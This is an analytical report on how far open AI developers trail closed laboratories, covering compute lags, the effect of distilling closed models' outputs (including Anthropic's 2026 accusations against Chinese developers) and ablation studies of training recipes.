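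*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The weaker chips would therefore add about a month and a half to the training run. But the final run may use only a fifth of a project's total compute. If the experiments ran at the same speed as the final run, with no pauses for thought between them, the whole project would take 245 days on the Huawei chips and 25 on Nvidia's, a difference of more than seven months.

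Better knowledge would let a follower skip some of that work. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12%, close to Zhipu AI's, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they are not enough to determine how much experimentation followers avoid.

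### Can copying make up for a tenfold disadvantage?

Ho argued in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference through better research or copying. Ho's premise is that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

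Ho grants that scarce compute encourages efficiency. DeepSeek developed MLA, a version of attention that needs less memory, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. A company with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods help more in larger runs, which favours the leaders. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho also notes that OpenAI and Google produced the main advances behind today's models, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

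That historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies had both the most compute and many of the best researchers. Ho acknowledges that the inventors may not have needed much compute to come up with their ideas. A follower with strong researchers might make the next advance, but it would still have to show that the idea works at scale.

Ho gives four reasons to doubt that copying is enough:

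- Innovation economists seem to think that knowledge spreading between firms matters a great deal, but Ho doubts that even they would expect it to offset a tenfold difference in compute. In one study, when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rose by 2–3%.
- A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to move ahead.
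- MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend most of their research compute on things other than final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of experiments.
- Leaders copy too. They read the research that open developers publish and hire people away from universities and smaller companies.

As Ho concedes, the finding about market value is weak evidence about compute. The spending figures can also be read more optimistically for followers. A company that could learn everything OpenAI had learned from its experiments would have to pay only for the final runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024. It could then match OpenAI's existing models while spending about a tenth as much. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are clearly not in that position, but their budgets don't show why. They may be testing new ideas of their own, or repeating experiments because they don't know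 the results the leaders already have.

Ho's conclusion concerns keeping level with the leaders, and a company can fail at that while staying only months behind. Suppose both sides know the same methods, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year as it buys more chips and everyone's methods improve. A follower with $1/R$ of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after

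$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

With $R = 10$ and an assumed $g$ of 10, the delay is a year, all of it due to compute. With $R = 20$, it is about 16 months, within the range of 12 to 18 months given in the DeepSeek minutes. Most benchmark estimates of the lag are shorter, between three and ten months. Either effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, or the gap in final training runs is smaller than the gap in total compute, or something else is helping the followers. Ho thinks the most likely help is training on the leaders' outputs, which probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

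How much a lasting compute gap matters also depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose compute spending keeps growing with a follower whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is training compute. Scales such as the ECI grow much faster, roughly in line with $\log C$, so a fixed tenfold compute disadvantage would leave a constant gap, and a growing disadvantage would leave a widening one.

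Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programmers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. For them, the follower's model will eventually be almost as good as the leader's, because neither model can be right more than 100% of the time. The other programmer wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate, and will keep preferring the model built with more compute.

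## How training on closed models' outputs distorts the measurements

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, makes open developers look more knowledgeable than they are in most comparisons of released models. There is little evidence on the size of this effect, but it suggests that without distillation, a developer could need several times as much training compute to get the same scores on a broad range of tests. An effect that large could explain DeepSeek's apparent lead over OpenAI at equal compute.

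### What a teacher model passes on

"Distillation" originally described a narrower technique, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities its teacher assigns to each possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that closed laboratories do not expose the information this requires. Outsiders instead send the teacher prompts, collect its answers and train their own model to predict them.

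Suppose a closed laboratory spends months building practice tasks in accounting and working out how to reward good solutions, until its model works through tax questions in a sensible order. A rival that trains on a hundred thousand of that model's answers gets a model that takes similar steps. The rival still doesn't know how the laboratory built the tasks or which rewards failed, so it could not produce the same improvement in a subject where the laboratory's model is weak.

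*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several ways to use a teacher model, which pass on different things to the student. A student trained to copy outputs imitates the teacher's answers and, where the student's developer can get it, the reasoning that led to them. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning to prevent others from copying it.

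A developer can also use a teacher to make or clean synthetic data, for example by having it write new exercises or find errors in existing text. Interconnects considers most distillation fairly benign processing of this kind, which many models can do. Much of the benefit is computing power, since a company that has money but can't buy enough chips is paying to use someone else's. That part of the benefit should be counted as compute, $C$, rather than teacher access, $T$.

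When a closed model works as a grader, the student attempts a task and the teacher scores its attempts. Almost any model can check a sum, but CNAS notes that only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language. A score contains much less information than a worked answer, so the student has to find the solution itself, though it learns the teacher's standard for a good one.

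### Which way each measure errs

The knowledge gap is defined for two developers with the same teacher models. In practice, an open developer can train on the outputs of a stronger rival's models, while the frontier laboratory has no stronger rival to learn from. When an open developer does this, its benchmark scores include gains that came from the closed laboratory's knowledge. *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post by Buck and Anders, also concludes that, because of distillation, the capability gap understates how far behind open developers' algorithms are.

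Training on a closed model's outputs shortens the replication lag. Suppose a teacher's outputs raise a model's scores as much as multiplying its training compute by $d$ would. Without the teacher, the developer would have to wait $\ln d / \ln g$ years for its effective compute to grow that much, where $g$ is again the yearly growth factor. With a $d$ of 3 and an assumed $g$ of 10, the wait is almost six months, so a measured lag of four months would have been about ten months without the teacher.

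At equal compute, a teacher raises the open model's capability residual and makes the closed laboratory's advantage look too small. The correction to the multiplier is

$$m_{\text{corrected}} = d \times m_{\text{measured}}$$

The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 gave an $m$ of 0.16 to 0.4. If training on a closed model's outputs helped DeepSeek as much as 2.5× to 6× more compute would, correcting for it would raise $m$ to 1, where neither company has an advantage. Uncertainty about GPT-5's compute is still larger than this correction.

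A team trying to reproduce a reasoning model from a published recipe might start by training on another reasoning model's answers. If the resulting model reaches the target score, the team has shown that those answers are useful, but the recipe might have failed without them.

Closed laboratories also use teacher models, which can bias a comparison in the other direction. According to Interconnects, they keep some models internal to generate synthetic data, and Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints. A closed model trained this way looks efficient for its compute, so an open developer without an equally good teacher would look less knowledgeable than it is. The bias favours open developers only if they gain more from teachers than the closed laboratory does, which is most likely when the closed model is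 the strongest of its time.

### How much a teacher helps

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own R1. Epoch AI reports scores for R1 and four of the resulting models. R1's size here includes only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
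| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of R1's score on AIME, a harder set of maths problems. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it scores less than nine points above random guessing. A developer that judged the students by MATH alone would conclude that almost all of R1's ability had transferred.

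Epoch AI interprets the results as saving several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It sees this difference as a reason not to rely on either test, and looks for cases where a model kept its abilities across many subjects.

Olmo 3 is one such case. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Compute is proportional to tokens for models of equal size, so Olmo 3 used roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the gain from distillation, because other parts of the recipe probably contributed. The bound holds only if the rest of Olmo 3's recipe was at least as good as its competitors' and those competitors did not use teacher models. If they did, distillation could have reduced Olmo 3's compute by more than a factor of six.

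OpenAI's "mini" models are another case. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. This example concerns parameters and the other concerns tokens, and Epoch AI takes them as weak evidence for a severalfold saving across a broad set of tests.

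A rival may get less than this from a closed model. DeepSeek could train the Qwen models on R1's full reasoning, while a developer that sees only Claude's final answers has poorer training data. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, and rivals appear to have collected far more than that from Claude.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes each campaign to one of the three companies "with high confidence". The token counts below are Anthropic's exchange counts multiplied by 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Interconnects assumes.

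| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic describes all three uses of a teacher. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria for reinforcement learning. Others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. Anthropic also says developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

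Interconnects considers DeepSeek's volume too small to have mattered and suspects that a small team was experimenting. But there were about a fifth as many exchanges as examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so they could have helped with a narrow skill. Interconnects thinks the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" post-training, since Olmo 3's set of worked examples came to only 20 billion tokens. But it doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in these companies' abilities.

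Anthropic's figures grew during the year. In June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The periods overlap, so the counts should not be added. At 10,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, over a quarter of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining. That is far more than a developer needs for worked examples, so either the exchanges were shorter or Alibaba used many of them for other work, such as processing data.

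The US government adopted and extended the accusation. A White House memorandum in April described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI and calling distillation the core of their development strategy.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. CNAS argues similarly that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. It may well be worthwhile, but a company short of chips could benefit from renting Claude's computing power even if its model learned little that it could not have learned elsewhere. Usage can also include ordinary work. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming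 tool, for its own software development.

Some of the agencies' details are also difficult to reconcile with release dates. They list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out after the original R1, so they could have influenced only later versions. The agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that the timing makes any such effect unlikely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which would fit the agencies' account but does not show how much K3 gained. If the agencies are right, Kimi K3's 95-day lag at release partly reflects its access to Claude.

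### Why a teacher cannot replace reinforcement learning

Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation is becoming less important. Its main use is in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer trains on perhaps a million prompts with good answers before starting reinforcement learning. This can be very useful when the developer is extending a model to a new field, such as research-level physics. But matching the performance of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 takes much more work, including more rounds of data generation and filtering and a long stretch of reinforcement learning.

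In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot substitute another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that strong graders do not get around this, because grading is messy and a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use for it. Lambert adds that a focus on distillation overlooks the environments in which models practise. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount.

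The best model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller model sometimes teaches better. Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, both report difficulty improving their recipes by switching to the strongest models. MiniMax still seems to have wanted the newest model. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

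Lambert's argument establishes that distillation is not sufficient. It does not establish that its contribution is small, because the two methods reinforce each other. CNAS points out that a model can solve more of its practice problems after fine-tuning and so has more successes to learn from. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, its chance of at least one success is

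$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 16 attempts and a $p$ of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, so the model will almost never receive a reward. If training on the teacher's answers raises $p$ to 5%, the chance is 56%. Reinforcement learning may then produce most of the final improvement and use most of the compute, although it would have made almost no progress on that task without the teacher.

### Possible corrections

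Benchmark results alone cannot separate a developer's own progress from the effect of training on a teacher model's outputs. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which could mean that engineering skills are easier to distil. But companies with limited resources would produce the same pattern by concentrating on useful skills. Correcting for distillation requires information about how each model was trained.

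The easiest approach is to compare only models whose developers document their teachers. This requires little more than reading technical reports, but it excludes most of the leading open-weight models, and the remaining models are better evidence about public recipes than about the best open developers. None of the lag or equal-compute estimates discussed so far sorts models this way. A documented teacher may also have been trained on the outputs of an undocumented one. For example, once a Chinese developer's open-weight model has acquired abilities from Claude, others can distil them from that model without dealing with Anthropic.

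Researchers have tried to identify hidden teachers from the words and phrases that a model uses unusually often. Epoch AI describes one such analysis, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. Similar wording could at most identify the teacher, not the value of $d$.

Another approach is to use models trained before strong teachers existed. Cottier's study of GPT-3 nearly does this, although that was not its purpose. Meta had no stronger public chatbot to copy when it built OPT-175B, and it took about 23 months to match GPT-3. The comparison requires no extra work, but it comes from a period when OpenAI published most of its method and Meta started late. We therefore can't attribute the drop from 23 months to today's lag of three to ten months to distillation.

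Training the same model twice, once with a closed teacher's data and once without, would measure the effect directly. CNAS considers this infeasible for outside analysts studying a leading Chinese model, because they lack the base model, the developer's private data and the distilled data. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A team could run a smaller experiment by repeating only Olmo 3's post-training, with and without a closed teacher, since the base model is public. Post-training took about nine days on 1,024 chips, or roughly 440,000 dollars at two dollars per chip-hour, so the two runs would cost under a million dollars, plus the price of the teacher's answers. The team would also need the closed laboratory's permission, because the terms of service for these models forbid using outputs to build competitors. The run without the teacher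 should get the same budget to make its own data. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of having more data.

DeepSeek's Qwen student models are a partial precedent, and CNAS recommends further controlled experiments of this kind. The results of such experiments might not carry over to the frontier, because a grader's effect probably differs between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

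Anthropic could run a more realistic test than outsiders could, because it has records of the exchanges it attributes to each company. It could train an open-weight base model on its models' answers from those exchanges and measure the improvement. The test would leave out data from other laboratories' models, but it would replace guesses about the value of 100 billion tokens with a measurement.

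Anthropic's new defences may also provide a natural experiment. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) puts the early reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an equivalent range, a 10 to 100 times fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. If Claude's outputs were essential, companies that relied on them should fall further behind once they have used up their existing data. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale eleven days after the announcement, too soon to show an effect. Later models will be a better test, unless their developers switch to other teacher models.

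### Whether distillation should count as open knowledge

A reasonable objection to any of these corrections is that subtracting everything distillation contributes would treat real expertise as if it were borrowed. Distillation is a published technique that every large developer uses, and getting it to work takes skill. Interconnects describes cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and says Chinese laboratories have probably become especially good at avoiding such problems. Open developers also distil from their own models. Zhipu AI's recipe for GLM-5, as Interconnects describes it, uses distillation to pass abilities from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next.

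The objection is right about the skill, which belongs to $K$. An open developer that extracts more than its rivals from the same teacher knows something they don't, and a correction should preserve that advantage. Access to a particular closed model belongs to $T$, because a developer can lose it without losing any knowledge. A matched pair with and without a closed teacher measures skill and access together, so subtracting its whole effect would overcorrect. Separating them would require giving several developers the same teacher and comparing the results.

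Whether to include the benefit of distillation also depends on why the gap is being measured. Someone forecasting how good open models will be next year should include it, provided that access to closed models stays roughly as it is. Someone asking whether an open developer could build a frontier model if it had the chips should exclude it, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger rival whose outputs it can train on. A student model sometimes surpasses its teacher, but the developer would still have to find the next method itself.

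## Testing recipe components one at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a recipe to measure how much it contributed. Ablations are more useful for showing which parts of a recipe could give closed developers a large hidden advantage than for measuring the whole knowledge gap. Estimating the gap this way would mean measuring what every component of a fully open recipe contributes, then attributing the rest of a closed model's performance to unknown technique. Published experiments show that the result would be unreliable, because a component's contribution depends on how much compute the developer uses and which other components are present. Outsiders also cannot run these experiments on closed models.

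### A multiplier that changes with scale

A compute multiplier is usually a single number, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, $f(C)$. If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the performance that two methods reach with a given amount of compute, then $f(C)$ satisfies

$$P_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = P_{\text{old}}(C)$$

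If $f(10^{18}) = 3$, the new method matches the old one's performance at $10^{18}$ FLOP with a third of the compute. (This $f$ has one input and gives a multiplier, unlike the performance function $f(C, K, D, T)$.) A small-scale experiment correctly estimates the gain for a large model if $f$ is constant, but underestimates it if $f$ rises with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, tried at least three learning rates for each version, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which is the model's error in predicting text.

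| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

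The changes saved less together than their separate gains predicted. A second model lacked four post-2017 changes to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a saving of 3.55×, but the measured saving was 1.33×. Including the earlier switch from LSTMs to Transformers raises the predicted saving to 21.7× and the measured saving to 7.9×. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes.

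The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the combined figures come from curves fitted through models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. When both are measured from individual runs, the four changes together save 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the overestimate with an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so anyone who tested it in the modern car would overestimate how much engines have improved.

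### The two changes behind most of the historical gain

These savings are far smaller than the progress they are meant to explain. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Combining the measured 7.9× with rough estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenisers (which split text into tokens) gives a total saving of only about 76×.

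Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the curve

$$L = 1.9 + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $k$ is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer therefore improves faster as compute grows, which is why its advantage over the LSTM widened in the figures that Epoch AI cites from this study. Undoing the four later changes barely affected the slope, leaving $\alpha$ at 0.089.

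The other change with growing benefits was a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training text. Guidance from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured model size too heavily. The Chinchilla results of 2022 showed that size and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from this correction instead of measuring it.

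At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the reconstruction is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The 352 is for replacing LSTMs with Transformers, the 3.7 is for the Chinchilla correction, and the 2.6 is for everything else, including 2× for mixture-of-experts that they took from other research. Because the gains multiply, they compare shares on a logarithmic scale:

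$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.88$$

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Both are public and any open developer can use them, so they contribute nothing to today's knowledge gap. The totals of 3,360 and 22,000 both describe the field's history, so the 6.5-fold difference between them does not measure the effect of secret techniques. It could come from data selection, tokenisers, many small changes or errors in the estimates.

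The total also depends on a very long extrapolation. At the study's 40 tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The 2023 figure is almost five orders of magnitude higher, and GPT-5's estimated compute is more than eight orders higher. If the loss measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP is held fixed, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930×. The two changes' share of the total has been much steadier. They account for close to 90% in both versions and more than half in all the sensitivity tests.

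The answer also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. Together, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction give about 1,300×. The fitted curves roughly reproduce this if the Transformer's compute is fixed at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but give only about 230× if the LSTM's compute is fixed at that value. For the knowledge gap, the relevant figure is how much compute the less efficient developer would need to reach the same performance as the more efficient one, whose compute is held fixed.

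Changing the baseline can even make measured progress disappear. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and never changed the method, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×. Only the comparison with an ordinary Transformer is useful for measuring the knowledge gap, because open developers are not training LSTMs.

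### Data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, partly because losses on different texts are not comparable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained different combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12.0× and newer model recipes by 3.7×.

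Multiplying those gains predicts a 44× saving in compute, but changing the dataset and model recipe together saved only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. This is surprising because their effects on scores were nearly additive, with the sum of one effect for the dataset and one for the model recipe explaining 88% of the variation across the 49 combinations. Even when effects on scores add, the compute savings may not multiply, because they also depend on how steeply each score rises with compute.

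Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for larger models, which can train on mediocre text with little loss in performance. A developer that filters hard also has less text left and must repeat it more often. Patel and Han mainly tested better selections of public web text and did not test synthetic data or material written by paid experts, so their result provides little evidence about the data on which closed laboratories spend the most money.

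The Olmo 3 team tested data more thoroughly than most developers have in public. To choose the pretraining mix, it trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, each for 3 billion tokens, and used the results to predict which mix would work best. Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Olmix*. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the chosen mix of web topics made the model better at predicting correct answers on most of the 54 tasks, but worse on 13.

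This finding did not carry over to midtraining, a short stage on higher-quality data after the main pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the optimised web proportions at this stage after finding them no better than the natural ones.

The team first ran a small-scale test of candidate datasets for midtraining. It usually trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the new source mixed with 5 billion from the web, and compared it with a model trained only on web text. For maths alone, it evaluated 25 sources in 80 runs. Sources that looked promising went into full runs of 100 billion tokens, which showed how well they worked together. The table gives scores from three of those comparisons.

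| Mix tested | Compared with | Maths | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With worked reasoning and instructions | Same number of tokens without them | 48.7 against 43.1 | 24.4 against 23.3 | 68.1 against 66.7 |
| Web text, maths, code and reasoning only | Final mix | 60.8 against 57.3 | 35.6 against 31.2 | 65.9 against 73.1 |
| No maths, code or reasoning | Final mix | 27.5 against 57.3 | 11.9 against 31.2 | 72.5 against 73.1 |

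The maths-heavy mix beat the final mix on maths and code but scored about seven points lower on question answering. A closed model may therefore lead on code because its laboratory gave code more weight, rather than because it used a secret method.

Some of these gains also came from teacher models. Two of the new reasoning datasets contain solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a small test, adding these datasets raised a coding score from 7.9 to 19.5. That increase reflects both the team's skill in designing the tasks ($K$) and its access to closed models ($T$).

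An ablation's result can also reflect a formatting accident. When the team left special chat markers in its instruction data, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49 to 0. The model had started printing the markers in its answers, and the score fell mostly because the grading software couldn't extract those answers.

### Post-training

After midtraining and a stage on long documents, Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which trains a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter model changed as follows.

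| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

The last column shows the effect of extra compute without a new method. The team ran the same reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the IFBench score rose by 20 points. Someone who compared only the two finished models might have credited the improvement to a better technique.

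The gain at each stage also depends on the stages before it. Reinforcement learning helped more after preference tuning than directly after fine-tuning. In another test, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on reasoning written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the model got worse. But it improved when they used the same kind of answers in preference tuning, paired with poorer ones from a much smaller Qwen model. A test of fine-tuning alone would have suggested that the Qwen3 32B answers were useless.

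The team could not test its reinforcement learning as thoroughly, because the runs took too long and cost too much. It tried each dataset separately for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested new algorithms mainly on maths, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mix for the larger model.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a much larger budget for this question. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. For each recipe they fitted the share of unseen problems solved, $R$, to the curve

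$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning and $R_0$ is the starting score. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

The researchers first added changes to a basic recipe, including one that addressed rounding errors. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities, which can disrupt learning. Calculating the final layer more precisely in both raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin of error. A compute multiplier cannot express this gain, because without the fix no amount of compute would raise performance above 0.52.

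Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time, the precision fix made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Most of the reduced recipes reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. For example, restoring an older loss function lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, the older version would need about 1.16 times the compute to reach 90% of the possible gain.

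The precision fix therefore helped a lot when added to a weak recipe but made almost no difference when removed from a strong one. In the small-Transformer experiments, by contrast, removing components separately overstated their value. Two hypothetical pairs of components, each with a combined saving of 2×, show how both can happen.

| How the components interact | True joint gain | Estimate from adding each one to the basic recipe | Estimate from removing each one from the full recipe |
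|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 2× | 2 × 2 = 4× | 1 × 1 = 1× |
| Each works only with the other | 2× | 1 × 1 = 1× | 2 × 2 = 4× |

A researcher could avoid the problem by testing every combination. ScaleRL has eight main components, which makes $2^8$, or 256, combinations. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, the tests would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times the budget of the whole study.

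### From open recipes to closed models

Suppose that a closed pipeline is $g_c$ times as efficient as some old baseline and the best open recipe is $g_o$ times as efficient, with data, teachers and the closed laboratory's compute held equal. The knowledge gap is then

$$m = \frac{g_c}{g_o}$$

Running the complete open recipe gives $g_o$, including all interactions between components. Ablations divide that gain among the components without changing the total, so even perfect ablations would not improve an estimate of $m$. Estimating $m$ also requires $g_c$, and calculating $g_c$ requires the closed model's training compute, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

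Researchers who infer $g_c$ from open ablations instead have to assume that the closed pipeline uses the same components, but it may use different ones that do the same job. In the ScaleRL tests, for instance, two loss functions reached similar ceilings. A closed laboratory's private loss function might likewise be just a substitute for a public one and add little to the gap.

A laboratory could also lead without any secret component. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from existing methods, yet its performance ceiling was higher than those of four established recipes, including ones from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax. The advantage came from knowing which methods to combine, so a list of known methods could include every component of ScaleRL without explaining its lead.

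The inference also depends on gains holding at larger scale, but they often change with scale. With larger batches or longer answers, reinforcement learning improves more slowly at first but levels off at higher performance, so both would look worse in a short test. Averaging two midtraining runs raised the larger Olmo 3 model's maths score from about 66 to 69.7, but early tests on the smaller model had not shown similar gains. The modern Transformer's slope is only slightly steeper than the older one's (0.093 against 0.089), but this difference would make the later changes two to three times as valuable at GPT-5's estimated compute as at $10^{16}$ FLOP.

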